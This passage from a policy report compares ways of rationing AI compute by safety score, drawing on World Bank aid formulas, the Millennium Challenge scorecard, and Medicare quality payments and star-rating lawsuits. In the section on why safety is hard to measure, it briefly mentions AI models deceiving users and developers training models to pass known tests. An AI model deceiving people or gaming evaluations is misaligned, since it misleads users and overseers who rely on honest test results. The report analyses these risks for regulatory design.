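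Operations are also a poorer measure of AI output than tonnes are of glass output, because customers pay for answers. A company that gave the same answers with half the operations would have spare allowances only until the authority updated the company's output figure. The formula would reward better chips and cooling for longer than it rewarded better algorithms.

Safety is a small part of the paper. Besides the assistance factor, Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that a company would pay in advance and get back with interest if its AI model had caused no safety problems after a set period. An authority would need only a record of incidents to decide on refunds, but the deposit would account only for harm that had already happened and been noticed.

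### Why safety has no meter

Regulators can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel burned, because the fuel's carbon content determines how much it releases. Burning 1,000 tonnes of coal that is 70 per cent carbon releases about 2,570 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A verifier can check an operator's figure against the supplier's records of coal deliveries. An AI developer's safety can't be calculated from its purchases in the same way, because spending twice as much on safety research doesn't necessarily make a developer twice as safe.

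A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever plant emits it, so regulators can add tonnes together and companies can trade them. Safety has no common unit. One developer may be good at preventing theft of its models but bad at noticing when a model deceives its users, while another has the opposite strengths. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each ability counts.

Verifiers count a plant's emissions after they have happened, but safety largely concerns disasters that may never happen. A developer that ran a 1 per cent risk of disaster every month would have an 89 per cent chance of avoiding one for a year, so a year without a disaster proves little. A developer can also train a model to do well on a known test, whereas the gas from a chimney is the same whoever measures it.

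The closest AI equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide would be a unit of risk, as in the AI Futures Project's ceiling. But that ceiling depends on assessors' estimates, which can differ greatly, whereas two people weighing the same coal should agree to within a few per cent.

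## Development aid: a scored formula and a pass-fail scorecard

The quality of a government, like AI safety, can't be measured as directly as carbon dioxide, but two large aid programmes have tied money to it for more than twenty years. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA), which lends and grants money to the poorest countries, divides most of a fixed budget by a formula that raises each country's performance rating to a power. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency, makes large grants to a few countries at a time, and its board looks first at whether a country has passed a scorecard.

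### The World Bank's formula

Donors and the World Bank agree on a new IDA budget every three years. The current budget, for July 2025 to June 2028, is worth up to $100 billion. The Bank's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) puts the amount allocated by the performance formula at about $58 billion, for 78 eligible countries.

Every country first receives a base allocation of 15 million special drawing rights a year. These are a unit based on several major currencies, and 15 million of them come to about $20 million. The formula divides the rest in proportion to:

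population × (income per head)^(−0.125) × (performance rating)³

This formula has the same form as the safety-weighted share, with g = 3. Population and income take the place of the base share, and the rating takes the place of the safety score. Income makes little difference, since a country with half the income of another gets only about 9 per cent more per person. A country with twice the rating gets eight times as much per person.

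The rating is itself a weighted average, and the World Bank publishes the weights:

rating = 0.24 × policies + 0.68 × institutions + 0.08 × projects

"Policies" covers economic management, structural policies and social inclusion. "Institutions" covers public sector management, and "projects" reflects how well the Bank's existing projects in the country are going. World Bank staff score each country from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria. Only five of these concern institutions, but they account for more than two thirds of the rating.

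### Why the exponent went up and then down

The Bank has changed the exponent several times. The table shows how each version of the formula would have divided $100 between two countries with the same population and income, one rated 3.0 and the other 3.5 on everything.

| Period (fiscal years) | Exponent | Country rated 3.0 | Country rated 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–96 | 1.8 | $43 | $57 |
| 2001–08 | 2, plus a governance factor | $32 | $68 |
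| 2009–14 | 5 | $32 | $68 |
| 2015–17 | 4 | $35 | $65 |
| 2018–28 | 3 | $39 | $61 |

Raising the exponent from 2 to 5 left the split unchanged because the old formula was already as steep. Before 2009 the Bank multiplied the rating by a separate governance score raised to the power 1.5, then squared the result. A country that raised both scores by 1 per cent gained about 1 per cent from the rating and 1.5 per cent from governance, and squaring doubled the total to 5 per cent. When the Bank merged the governance score into the rating, it needed an exponent of 5 to keep the same spread. It later cut the exponent to 4 to send more money to the poorest countries, many of which are in or near conflict and have low ratings.

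In 1997 the formula also had cut-offs. It used a higher exponent for countries rated above 2.9, so by the Bank's own table a country just above 2.9 would have got about 45 per cent more per person than one just below. Adding bands to a weighted rule can therefore make it work much like a threshold. The Bank had dropped the bands by 2001.

The right exponent depends on how far apart the scores are. With an exponent of 5, the best-rated fifth of countries received about 2.7 times as much aid per person as the worst-rated fifth. In the running example, Developer A's safety score is 1.8 times C's, so an exponent of only 3 would give A nearly six times as much compute per unit of base share as C. A, B and C would get 73, 19 and 8 units.

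As with the safety scores, the starting point of the scale matters. If staff had scored the same countries from 0 to 5, the higher-scoring one would get 95 per cent more than the other, instead of 59 per cent more.

### What half a point is worth

Suppose two countries, P and Q, each have 30 million people and the same income, but P's rating is 3.0 and Q's is 3.5. If the formula gives P $200 million a year on top of the base allocation, it gives Q about $318 million.

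If P raised its rating to 3.5, it would gain about $115 million a year. To fund this, the other 77 countries would each lose only about 0.7 per cent of their formula money, so none would have much reason to object. Q would gain even more, about $150 million, by rising from 3.5 to 4.0, because the exponent is above 1.

Half a point on the whole rating is a large improvement, though. If P improved by half a point on just one of the five institutional criteria, its rating would rise by 0.068 and it would gain about $14 million a year. The same improvement on one of the other 11 criteria would bring in roughly $2 million if those 11 counted equally. Because of the Bank's weights, more than its own priorities, a government that wanted more money would work on its budget office or civil service before its trade policy.

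Small countries gain much less from a higher rating. A country of 100,000 people with P's rating and income would get the $20 million base allocation and less than $1 million from the formula. Raising its rating by half a point would increase the total by about 2 per cent. Since 2008 the Bank has raised the base allocation from 1.1 million to 15 million special drawing rights to help such countries, which has nearly removed their incentive to improve their ratings. A compute regulator that guaranteed every developer a minimum allowance would face the same choice between helping small developers and rewarding them for safety.

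### The Millennium Challenge scorecard

MCC's grants are called compacts, and they usually pay for several years of work on things like power lines and schools. MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the scorecard, which has 22 indicators. To pass it, a country must:

- pass at least 11 of the 22 indicators;
- pass the Personal Freedom indicator, by scoring more than 25 out of 60;
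- pass either Control of Corruption, by scoring above the median of its income group, or Government Accountability, by scoring more than 17 out of 40.

A country that passed 21 indicators but failed Personal Freedom would fail the scorecard. Inflation has a fixed limit of 15 per cent. On the 19 indicators without a fixed mark, a country has to beat the median of its group. The three groups are divided by income per head at $2,155 and $4,495.

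The rule was different for fiscal year 2025, when MCC used 20 indicators, according to its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). A country had to pass ten of them, including Control of Corruption and one of two others. A country can now fail Control of Corruption and still pass overall, although the board says it will look closely at the reason. Any government that worked on corruption because the indicator was compulsory has lost part of its reward.

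Medians make the scorecard less like a simple threshold than it looks. About half the countries in a group pass each median-based indicator, however well or badly the group governs itself. If every country improved equally, no country would pass an indicator that it had failed before. A former US ambassador to Côte d'Ivoire writes in the Atlantic Council's *The 'MCC Effect' is real. The Trump administration must not overlook it* that a country can improve and still fail an indicator because others improved more. With a fixed pool, the weighted formula also makes countries keep up with each other's improvements, but it rewards each small step.

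Medians would work badly for a handful of AI developers. With three developers, the median safety score is B's 0.60, and only A is above it. The scorecard's country groups also include countries that US law bars from receiving aid, such as North Korea and Eritrea, and their low scores make the median easier to beat.

### What one more indicator is worth

Suppose P and Q both pass the compulsory indicators and differ only in that P passes 10 indicators in total and Q passes 11. Only Q can be considered for a compact. If passing the scorecard gave a country a one in twenty chance each year of winning a $400 million compact, one more indicator would be worth about $20 million a year to P. A twelfth indicator would only give Q some protection against slipping back.

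Liberia's results show why a pass-fail scorecard gives a government more reason to improve some indicators than others. AllAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reports that the country passed 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than it needed, compared with 14 of 20 in 2023. It scored 9 per cent for employment opportunity and 36 per cent for child health, which appear to be its percentile ranks within its income group. Liberia could climb from 9 to 45 on employment opportunity without gaining a pass, but it would lose one if it slipped from 51 to 49 on another indicator. A government that cared only about the scorecard would concentrate on the indicators nearest the median and give up on those with the lowest scores.

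A compact also takes years to arrange. MCC's board selected Liberia in December 2024 to develop a second compact. AllAfrica's *Liberia* reports that the agency hopes to approve it by September 2027 and sign it in December 2027, three years after selection. The ministers who carry out the reforms may be out of office before the money comes. IDA's formula, by contrast, uses updated ratings to set each year's allocation.

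### Exceptions to the formula

The performance formula allocated 92 per cent of IDA's money in the budget that began in 2008. It now allocates 58 per cent, because the Bank and its donors have added separate funds for purposes such as crises, refugees and regional projects.

They have also added top-ups for countries in or near conflict. A country at risk of serious violence can get an extra 75 per cent of its formula allocation, and one recovering from conflict can get an extra 100 per cent (125 per cent until 2025). Seven countries received top-ups in 2018 and 15 did in 2025. With a 75 per cent top-up, P would get $350 million, more than Q, which has a better rating.

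The top-up for recovering countries is meant for those with a policy rating of 3.0 or lower. With it, P would get $400 million. If P lost the top-up as soon as its rating reached 3.1, its allocation would fall to about $220 million, which would give it a financial reason to keep its rating low. The Bank can avoid this by letting a country keep the top-up for a few years once it qualifies. A safety regulator that gave struggling developers extra compute would need a similar rule.

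For countries with debt problems, the Bank has attached a pass-fail condition to the formula since 2020. Every year it agrees a few actions with each country, such as publishing the country's debts. Until mid-2025, a country that missed an action could lose 10 per cent of its allocation if it was at moderate risk of being unable to pay its debts, and 20 per cent if it was at high risk. It could recover the money by finishing the action a year late. The number of countries that lost money rose from none in fiscal 2021 to 18 of 61 in fiscal 2025. Over those years the Bank withheld about 1.2 billion special drawing rights and gave back a little over 40 per cent of it.

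In July 2025 the Bank replaced the penalty with a bonus of 10 per cent of the formula allocation for countries that complete their actions. The financial effect is similar, since under both versions a country gets less if it does nothing than if it complies. The content of the actions matters more, because a government can publish a debt report once and still borrow carelessly. The Bank's own evaluators found in 2021 that many of the actions were one-time steps, which may have taken the place of lasting changes to institutions.

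### The board's discretion, and MCC since 2025

Passing the scorecard only allows a country to be considered. MCC's board also weighs the opportunity for economic growth and the money available, and the criteria for 2026 add "America First priorities", including trade, supply chains and openings for US businesses. A country that fails but is close to qualifying can still receive a separate kind of grant, which MCC calls a threshold programme.

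In December 2025 the board chose one new country for a compact, Ecuador, from an initial list of about a hundred. MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) mentions Ecuador's strong scorecard and the chance to strengthen US partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. The board gave similar reasons for choosing Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programmes. The scorecard narrows the field, and politics plays a large part in choosing among the remaining countries.

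US law excludes some countries before they reach the scorecard stage, for example because of a military coup or a failure to act against human trafficking. MCC's *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists 13 such countries, alongside 91 candidates with incomes of up to $8,105 per head. These exclusions work as a second pass-fail test, and no score on the indicators can make up for them.

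The agency's future was in doubt in 2025, when the Trump administration reviewed all US foreign aid. It has since continued with a new round of criteria, selections and candidates, but the review changed at least one compact that a government had already won. The San Pedro Sun's *Government of Belize Signs Modified MCC Compact to Strengthen Investments in Education* (2026) reports that $20 million of Belize's $125 million moved from education to energy, and that Belize agreed to contribute more of its own money. A reward is a weaker incentive if the donor can change it afterwards, and a compute allowance that changed with each administration would have the same problem for developers.

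Neither programme offers much evidence about lawsuits, because a government that receives less aid than it hoped for is in a weaker legal position than a company whose regulator has stopped it from using its own chips.

### Who does the measuring

IDA's ratings depend on the judgement of World Bank staff, whose employer also lends the money, and the project part of the rating measures how well the Bank's own projects are doing. The staff know the countries well, and the same people can apply the criteria everywhere, but governments have reason to argue with them and they have reason to keep relations friendly. The Bank has published the scores since 2005, so outsiders can challenge them. In 2023 its internal auditors reported that the allocation process was generally reliable, but stressed that someone should check the calculations and keep proper records.

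MCC takes its indicators from outside bodies as far as it can. Some are statistics, such as inflation or the share of girls who finish primary school. Others, including those on corruption and personal freedom, come from surveys and expert opinion. The former ambassador argues that good relations with Washington are therefore not enough to pass. But MCC can't improve the data, and it admits that they have gaps and lag behind events. The board uses its judgement to fill those gaps, so the last stage restores some of the discretion that outside indicators remove.

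An outside publisher can have interests of its own, as the World Bank did when it published its *Doing Business* rankings, which compared countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Findings of irregularities in the data became public in 2021. The governments the Bank ranked also own it, a conflict of interest much like that of the energy auditors whom companies in the EU's carbon market choose and pay.

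### Whether governments respond

MCC's *Who We Select* uses the term "MCC effect" for the good that MCC's criteria do beyond the projects it pays for. The ambassador describes one such effect in Côte d'Ivoire, which was far from passing the scorecard when President Alassane Ouattara took office in 2011. He made passing it a priority, and within a few years the country passed and won a compact that grew to more than $536 million. Its income then rose enough to move it into a group with tougher competition, where it failed in its first year but soon passed again.

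This testimony comes from someone arguing to save the agency, and it describes a country that succeeded. Ouattara is an economist who wanted foreign investors and might have made many of the same reforms anyway. The country's recovery from a violent conflict would also have improved some of its scores without MCC's help.

Johnson and Zajonc, and separately Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, tested for the scorecard's effect across many countries. This kind of study has to estimate what governments would have done without the scorecard, which is difficult because candidate countries were poorer than the comparison countries and were changing for many other reasons. Parks and Rice surveyed officials instead. Surveys can reveal motives that country statistics miss, but officials may credit a donor out of politeness or in the hope of a grant.

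Liberia offers a smaller piece of evidence. Its finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on keeping the country eligible (AllAfrica, *Liberia*, 2026). The office shows that the government takes the incentive seriously, but not whether the staff spend their time on reform or on making sure that the right figures reach the right publishers. AllAfrica's *Liberia On Cusp of Securing Second Compact* says that weak control of corruption and poor financial management had delayed a second compact for years, so the reward didn't bring quick reform there.

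The Bank's evidence on IDA mostly concerns where the money goes. Around 2008, the best-rated fifth of countries went from receiving 2.3 times as much aid per person as the worst-rated fifth to receiving 2.7 times as much, which shows that the formula favoured good ratings. A 2009 evaluation found that countries with higher ratings and larger allocations per person had on average made more progress in development. But well-run countries might progress faster even without the extra money, and neither finding shows that any government improved its institutions to raise its rating. An evaluation now under way, due in early 2027, will check whether the money reaches better-performing and needier countries, but not how it affects development. A separate team at the Bank is reviewing the ratings.

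The formula can be worth having even if no government improves in response to it. Its original justification was that aid does more good in well-run countries, a claim that the economists Craig Burnside and David Dollar supported in 2000 with evidence that aid raised growth only where economic policies were sound. The equivalent claim for compute would be that a unit does less harm when A uses it than when C does. This could be true even if C never improves, but only if the scores are right about which developer is safer. The race models described earlier also give reasons to doubt that the safer developer stays as careful once it has the extra compute.

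## Medicare quality payments and the lawsuits over them

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, uses both designs on the same hospitals. It returns a small part of their pay according to a quality score, and it fines the quarter of hospitals with the worst safety scores. Researchers can compare thousands of hospitals, so they have had a better chance of finding out whether either design works than they had with aid to governments. Medicare also pays bonuses to private insurers with high ratings, and several insurers have sued over how the government calculated the ratings.

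### Two calculations for one hospital

Congress created Hospital Value-Based Purchasing in 2010, and it rewards more than 3,000 hospitals, according to *An Exploratory Analysis of the Association between Hospital Quality Measures*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, withholds 2 per cent of each hospital's basic payments for inpatients. It then returns the whole pool:

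repayment = pool × (hospital's payments × score) / (sum of payments × score over all hospitals)

This is the safety-weighted share with g = 1, applied to 2 per cent of the money. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as death rates, infections, patients' opinions and cost. On most measures a hospital earns up to 10 points for how it compares with other hospitals or up to 9 for improving on its own past results, whichever is higher, so a hospital that starts far behind can still earn points.

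The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program penalises hospitals by rank. CMS scores each hospital on five infection rates and a composite of complications such as falls and blood clots. Each score measures how far the hospital is from the national average, with higher scores being worse, and CMS averages the six. The quarter of hospitals with the highest averages lose 1 per cent of their Medicare inpatient payments for a year, and the government keeps the money.

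Suppose four hospitals, W, X, Y and Z, each receive $100 million. For simplicity, both programmes apply to the full amount. CMS withholds $2 million from each and has $8 million to return.

| Hospital | Quality score | Gain or loss from the pool | Safety score (lower is better) | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 55 | +$0.75m | 0.42 | $1m | −$0.25m |
| X | 45 | +$0.25m | −0.60 | none | +$0.25m |
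| Y | 35 | −$0.25m | 0.40 | none | −$0.25m |
| Z | 25 | −$0.75m | 0.10 | none | −$0.75m |

W has the best quality score and still pays the fine, because the quality and safety scores overlap only partly. One more quality point would bring W about $33,000. If W lowered its safety score from 0.42 to 0.39, it would save $1 million, and Y would pay the fine instead, even though Y was no less safe than before. X and Z would gain nothing by improving their safety scores. If every hospital halved its infections, a quarter of them would still pay the fine.

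These incentives are small compared with those in the compute example. If a regulator divided 98 of the 100 units by base share and only 2 by the weighted formula, A's allowance would rise from 40 to about 40.2.

### Whether hospitals became safer

Andrew Ryan and colleagues published the best-known evaluation of the scored pool in 2017. They matched hospitals in the programme with exempt small rural hospitals that had similar earlier results, and compared them over the first four years. Clinical care and patients' experience improved no more at participating hospitals than at exempt ones. Deaths within 30 days among pneumonia patients fell by 0.43 percentage points more at participating hospitals, but the differences for heart attacks and heart failure were not statistically significant. For some measures the team had only a few dozen exempt hospitals, so it could have missed a modest effect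 on heart attack deaths.

Figueroa and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2016 with 4,267 hospitals, 1,348 of them outside the programme. *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* reports that they found no significant difference in mortality trends for the same three conditions. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* criticises this kind of comparison because exempt hospitals may differ from the others in ways that matching doesn't remove. It proposes comparing hospitals that depend heavily on Medicare with those that don't, since the first group has more money at stake.

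The fine's cut-off allows a sharper test because hospitals just above and just below it are nearly alike, so the fine is the likely cause of any later difference between them. Roshun Sankaran and colleagues used this method in 2019 on 3,238 hospitals, 708 of which had paid the fine in the first year. The fined hospitals later had 0.16 fewer targeted conditions per 1,000 stays, but the margin of error ran from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more, so the difference was not significant. Readmissions and deaths did not change significantly either.

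This method measures what happens to a hospital after a fine, but it can't show whether the threat of a fine made hospitals on both sides of the line more careful. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, came closer to testing the threat's effect by comparing infections after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which count towards the score, with infections after operations that don't. The study found no significant effect from the programme, though its data end in September 2015, a year after the first fines.

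*Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* covers these two programmes and a third, which cuts payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. It uses records from 14 states for 2007 to 2016 and finds no consistent improvement in the kinds of care the programmes targeted.

So neither design has a good record in hospitals, at least with 1 or 2 per cent of payments at stake. A compute regulator might put a developer's whole allowance at risk, and these studies can't show how strongly the developer would respond. They also can't show which design is better, because the two programmes use different measures and different amounts of money.

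Frequent changes to the scoring may be part of the explanation. In the first year of the scored pool, 70 per cent of the score came from whether staff followed recommended procedures, according to *Volatility and Persistence of Value-Based Purchasing Adjustments*. By 2016, patient outcomes counted for 40 per cent and efficiency for 25. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, suspect that similar updates to the safety score weakened the link between the fine and the quality of care. A hospital can hardly plan a five-year investment around a formula that may change twice in that time. AI tests go out of date faster than hospital measures, so a compute regulator would have to change its formula even more often.

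### Hospitals that treat the poor, and hospitals that look harder

Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, pay the fine more often. Rajaram and colleagues studied 3,284 hospitals in the first year and found that the odds of a fine were 36 per cent higher for safety-net hospitals than for others. The odds for the largest teaching hospitals were 2.6 times those for non-teaching hospitals, as *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* reports. CMS has since changed its method, but *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) still found that safety-net hospitals with major teaching programmes were twice as likely to pay as hospitals that were neither safety-net nor major teaching hospitals.

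These hospitals may be less safe, or their patients may be sicker in ways that the scores don't capture. Rajaram's team also found evidence that some of the better hospitals were being fined. They gave each hospital up to eight points for features such as accreditation, experience and advanced services. Of the hospitals with all eight points, 67 per cent paid the fine, compared with 13 per cent of those with none. The hospitals with more points also did better on other measures of care.

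Good hospitals may find more harm because they look for it. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues showed in 2013 that hospitals that scanned the most surgical patients for blood clots reported 13.5 clots per 1,000 patients, compared with 5.0 at those that scanned the fewest. Blood clots after surgery count towards the safety score, so a hospital could improve its score by ordering fewer scans. An AI developer that monitored its systems closely would have the same problem if its score depended on the number of incidents it found.

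An infection counts against a hospital only if the patient caught it there, and the hospital's own staff record whether it was already present on admission. In a 2019 paper, Hamsa Bastani, Joel Goh and Mohsen Bayati compared states with strict and weak rules on reporting such events. They estimated that hospitals wrongly coded about 10,000 infections a year as present on admission, some perhaps by mistake. They concluded that larger fines could make the problem worse, because hospitals would save more by miscoding an infection.

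Anirudh Saraswathula and colleagues found that Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore reported 162 quality measures to Medicare and other bodies in 2018. Preparing them took more than 108,000 hours of staff time and cost about $5.6 million. A hospital the size of W in the example could gain or lose less than $1 million from the scored pool. Measures that software drew directly from electronic records cost about $1,900 a year each, while those based on billing data cost about $37,600 because staff had to check and correct the codes.

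### A bonus at four stars

Medicare Advantage is the private version of Medicare, in which the government pays insurers a monthly amount for each member. Each October CMS rates the insurers' plans from one to five stars, in half-star steps. *Elevance Health, Inc. v. Becerra* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains how the ratings affect payment. CMS sets a benchmark, the most it will pay for an average member in an area, and the insurer submits a bid. If the bid is below the benchmark, the insurer receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it can spend on lower premiums or extra benefits. Once a plan reaches four stars, its benchmark rises, usually by about 5 per cent.

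Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 a month and an insurer bids $900.

| Rating | Benchmark | Part of the difference returned | Monthly rebate per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | $1,000 | 50% | $50.00 |
| 3.5 stars | $1,000 | 65% | $65.00 |
| 4 stars | $1,050 | 65% | $97.50 |
| 4.5 stars | $1,050 | 70% | $105.00 |

Moving from 3.5 to 4 stars is worth $39 million a year to an insurer with 100,000 members, and moving from 4 to 4.5 is worth $9 million. Alignment Healthcare's largest contract in California dropped from 4 stars to 3.5 when CMS released its latest ratings in October 2026, and the company's shares fell 23 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses*.

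In the 2024 ratings, CMS scored plans on up to 42 measures, converted each result into one to five stars, took a weighted average of the stars and rounded it to the nearest half star. A tiny difference in a result can therefore change the stars for that measure, which can in turn change the rounded rating. If all 42 measures counted equally, an extra star on one of them would raise the average by 0.024. If payments rose in proportion to the average, at the same overall rate, that star would be worth about $1.9 million a year to the insurer with 100,000 members. Because CMS rounds the average, it is usually worth nothing and occasionally worth $39 million.

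### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

A US company that objects to a federal agency's decision can usually ask a judge to overturn it as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge asks whether the agency followed its own rules, considered the important facts and arguments, explained its reasoning and treated similar cases alike, but doesn't rate the plan again. The judge can therefore uphold a decision that seems unwise, or overturn a sensible one because the agency broke its own rules to reach it. The judge normally considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones in court.

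### SCAN and Elevance: which year's line

CMS sets the lines between stars, called cut points, each year from the plans' results. To make them more predictable, it had promised that on measures scored out of 100, a cut point would not move by more than 5 percentage points from one year to the next. For the 2024 ratings, it began removing extreme results before calculating the cut points. To make the two years comparable, it recalculated the previous year's cut points by the new method and measured the 5-point limit from those.

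Suppose last year's line for four stars was 80, the recalculated line was 84 and this year's data put it at 88. If the limit on its yearly rise is measured from 80, the line can't go above 85, but if the limit is measured from 84, the line can move to 88. A plan that scored 86 would earn four stars on that measure by the first method and three by the second.

SCAN Health Plan, whose rating had fallen from 4.5 to 3.5 stars according to Chartis, sued over this. Bloomberg Law's *SCAN Health Wins Lawsuit Against HHS Over Bonus Payments* (2024) puts the bonuses at stake at $250 million. On 3 June 2024 Judge Carl Nichols ruled for SCAN, holding that the text "leaves only one reasonable interpretation" and that CMS had to use the cut points it had actually applied the year before. Another insurer, Zing Health, quoted his words in its *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) to support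 its own case.

Four days later Judge Randolph Moss reached the same conclusion in Elevance's case. Elevance had said its lower ratings could reduce its revenue by $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Grants UnitedHealth Group's Request for New 'Star Rating'*. But only one of the companies that sued, a Blue Cross insurer in Georgia, had shown that the error affected its rating. On one measure it had 0.37 complaints per 1,000 members, and the cut point for four stars was 0.32, a difference of one complaint per 20,000 members. With the old cut points, better marks on this and two other measures would have raised its overall rating from 3 to 3.5 stars.

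CMS had announced in 2020 that it would recalculate the old cut points, and it had a good reason to. It lost in court because it had described the plan in the explanation accompanying its regulation but not in the regulation itself. It then recalculated the 2024 ratings for every insurer.

### UnitedHealthcare and Humana: the test calls

CMS uses test callers to check whether insurers' call centres can serve people who don't speak English. In 2024 a French-speaking test caller reached a UnitedHealthcare agent, heard a voice cut out, said "Hello?" in English and then waited in silence for about eight minutes until the agent hung up. CMS counted the call as a failure. One failure is enough to drop a call centre below five stars on that measure, and this one lowered the overall rating of several plans by half a star, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas in *UnitedHealthcare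 Benefits of Texas, Inc. v. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2024).

Judge Jeremy Kernodle ruled that the decision was arbitrary. Under CMS's published guidelines, callers were supposed to ask an introductory question and then judge the answer, but this caller never asked one. CMS argued that requiring a caller to question a silent line would be absurd. The judge replied that CMS was responsible for any absurd results because it had written the guidelines. He ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call. An analyst estimated that this was worth about $10 million to UnitedHealthcare, according to Healthcare Dive. Becker's *UnitedHealthcare beats CMS in Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuit* reports that Centene, another insurer, claimed a single call had cost it $73 million.

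The judge's other ruling may worry AI regulators more. Two private contractors had made the calls, assessed them and recommended how to resolve disputed ones, and CMS had copied their reasoning almost word for word. Judge Kernodle held that an agency can't hand such judgements to private companies unless Congress authorises it, even if the agency makes the final decision. He relied on an appeals court ruling about telephone subsidies that the Supreme Court overturned in June 2025, so this part of his decision now carries less weight. But most plans for AI safety testing depend on third-party assessors, and a law that expressly authorised them would avoid this objection.

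Humana had much more to lose. The share of its members in plans with four or more stars fell from 94 per cent to 25 per cent in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Humana to appeal loss in MA star ratings lawsuit*. Bloomberg analysts estimated that the drop would cost Humana $1 billion to $3 billion in 2026, according to Home Health Care News' *Judge Dismisses Humana's Medicare Advantage Star Ratings Lawsuit Against CMS* (2025). Humana disputed three interpreter calls, arguing that CMS should have let its call centre ring back after the line dropped. Judge Reed O'Connor, also in Texas, dismissed its first lawsuit in July 2025 because it had sued before finishing its appeal within CMS. Humana sued again, and in October he issued a final ruling against it.

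Humana appealed, and a federal appeals court was due to hear the case in December 2026, according to *3 Argument Sessions Healthcare Attys Should Watch In Dec* (Ferrarin, 2026). By then, the year in which Humana would have received the disputed bonus was nearly over, and its largest contract had already returned to four stars.

### From the calls to the whole rating

Clover Insurance Company challenged the measures themselves. In May 2026 Judge Lisa Wood in Georgia held that Congress had limited the ratings to three kinds of survey and clinical data that CMS was already collecting in 2003. She threw out ten measures for that reason and ten more because CMS hadn't asked for public comment as the law required. Clover's rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5 stars, half a star more than it had asked for, according to Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars A Federal Court Again Upends CMS's Medicare Advantage Ratings*.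 Clover had estimated its loss at about $120 million. In another federal court, Judge O'Connor had rejected a similar argument about public comment from Humana.

Judge Wood let CMS update the survey questions but not use data beyond those three kinds. A similar limit would be much worse for AI. If a 2027 law listed the kinds of safety evidence that could count towards a compute allowance, a court might hold the regulator to that list years later, when developers were building very different systems.

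CMS then recalculated every insurer's ratings using only the permitted data and promised that nobody's rating would fall. It also appealed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS appeals court decision behind 2026 MA star ratings recalculations*. The new ratings led to more lawsuits. Becker's *SCAN, Alignment sue CMS over 2026 star ratings recalculation* reports that the two insurers sued in July to raise their ratings from 4 stars to 4.5. By November, UnitedHealth was asking a Georgia court to cancel dozens of its 2027 ratings (Ferrarin, 2026, *UnitedHealth Joins Wave Of Medicare Advantage Rating Suits*). Clover's 2027 rating for most of its members was 5 stars without the 20 measures and would have been 4.5 with them.

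CMS has also won cases. In *Alignment Healthcare, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia largely upheld CMS's ratings of three plans but cancelled one of those ratings. An appeals court upheld the rulings in CMS's favour in July 2026, according to AHLA's *D.C. Circuit Tosses Alignment Healthcare's Challenge to Medicare Advantage Star Ratings* (2026). The same appeals court had rejected a Louisiana insurer's claim a month earlier, according to Rothauser's *DC Circ. Backs CMS In Medicare Advantage Rating Fight* (2026). Insurers keep suing because a lawsuit costs very little compared with a bonus of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

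### Hospitals can't sue over their scores

Hospitals rarely bring such cases because Congress restricted court review. The law that created the scored pool bars courts from reviewing the choice of measures, the standards, the scoring method or the calculation of a hospital's score. Hospitals can ask CMS to correct a miscalculation, but its decision is final. A similar provision bars review of the list of conditions behind the fine and the criteria for choosing which hospitals pay it.

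Judges have read such bars on court review both broadly and narrowly. In 2016 the appeals court in Washington refused to hear a Florida hospital's claim that the government had used out-of-date figures for another Medicare payment. The law barred review of the government's estimates, and the judges decided that this covered the data behind them. In 2019 the same court let laboratories challenge how the government collected price data, although the law barred review of the prices it set using that data.

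The bar on judicial review has saved CMS from having to phone every hospital, as happens in France, but it has also left CMS and Congress to repair the faults in the scores. Rajaram's team showed the uneven effect on safety-net and teaching hospitals in 2015, and Serpa's team still found it in 2024. Hospitals did win a change to the separate readmissions penalty by lobbying Congress. Since 2018, that penalty has compared hospitals with others that treat a similar proportion of poor patients.

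### What either choice would mean for compute

If the law allowed developers to sue over their safety scores, those close to a pass-fail threshold would have strong reason to dispute each test, as the insurers did. Under a weighted rule, few single tests would be worth a lawsuit, but the scoring method would be, since changing it could move every allowance at once. A regulator that scored developers by formula and then rounded the results into a few bands, as CMS does, would give developers reason to bring both kinds of lawsuit.

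CMS could calm the insurers by raising some ratings and lowering none, because the extra bonuses come from the federal budget. A regulator dividing a fixed pool of compute couldn't do this. If a court raised B's score from 0.60 to 0.66 and the regulator promised that A and C would lose nothing, the allowances would total about 102 units under a cap of 100. The regulator would have to exceed the cap or take units back from developers that had done nothing wrong.

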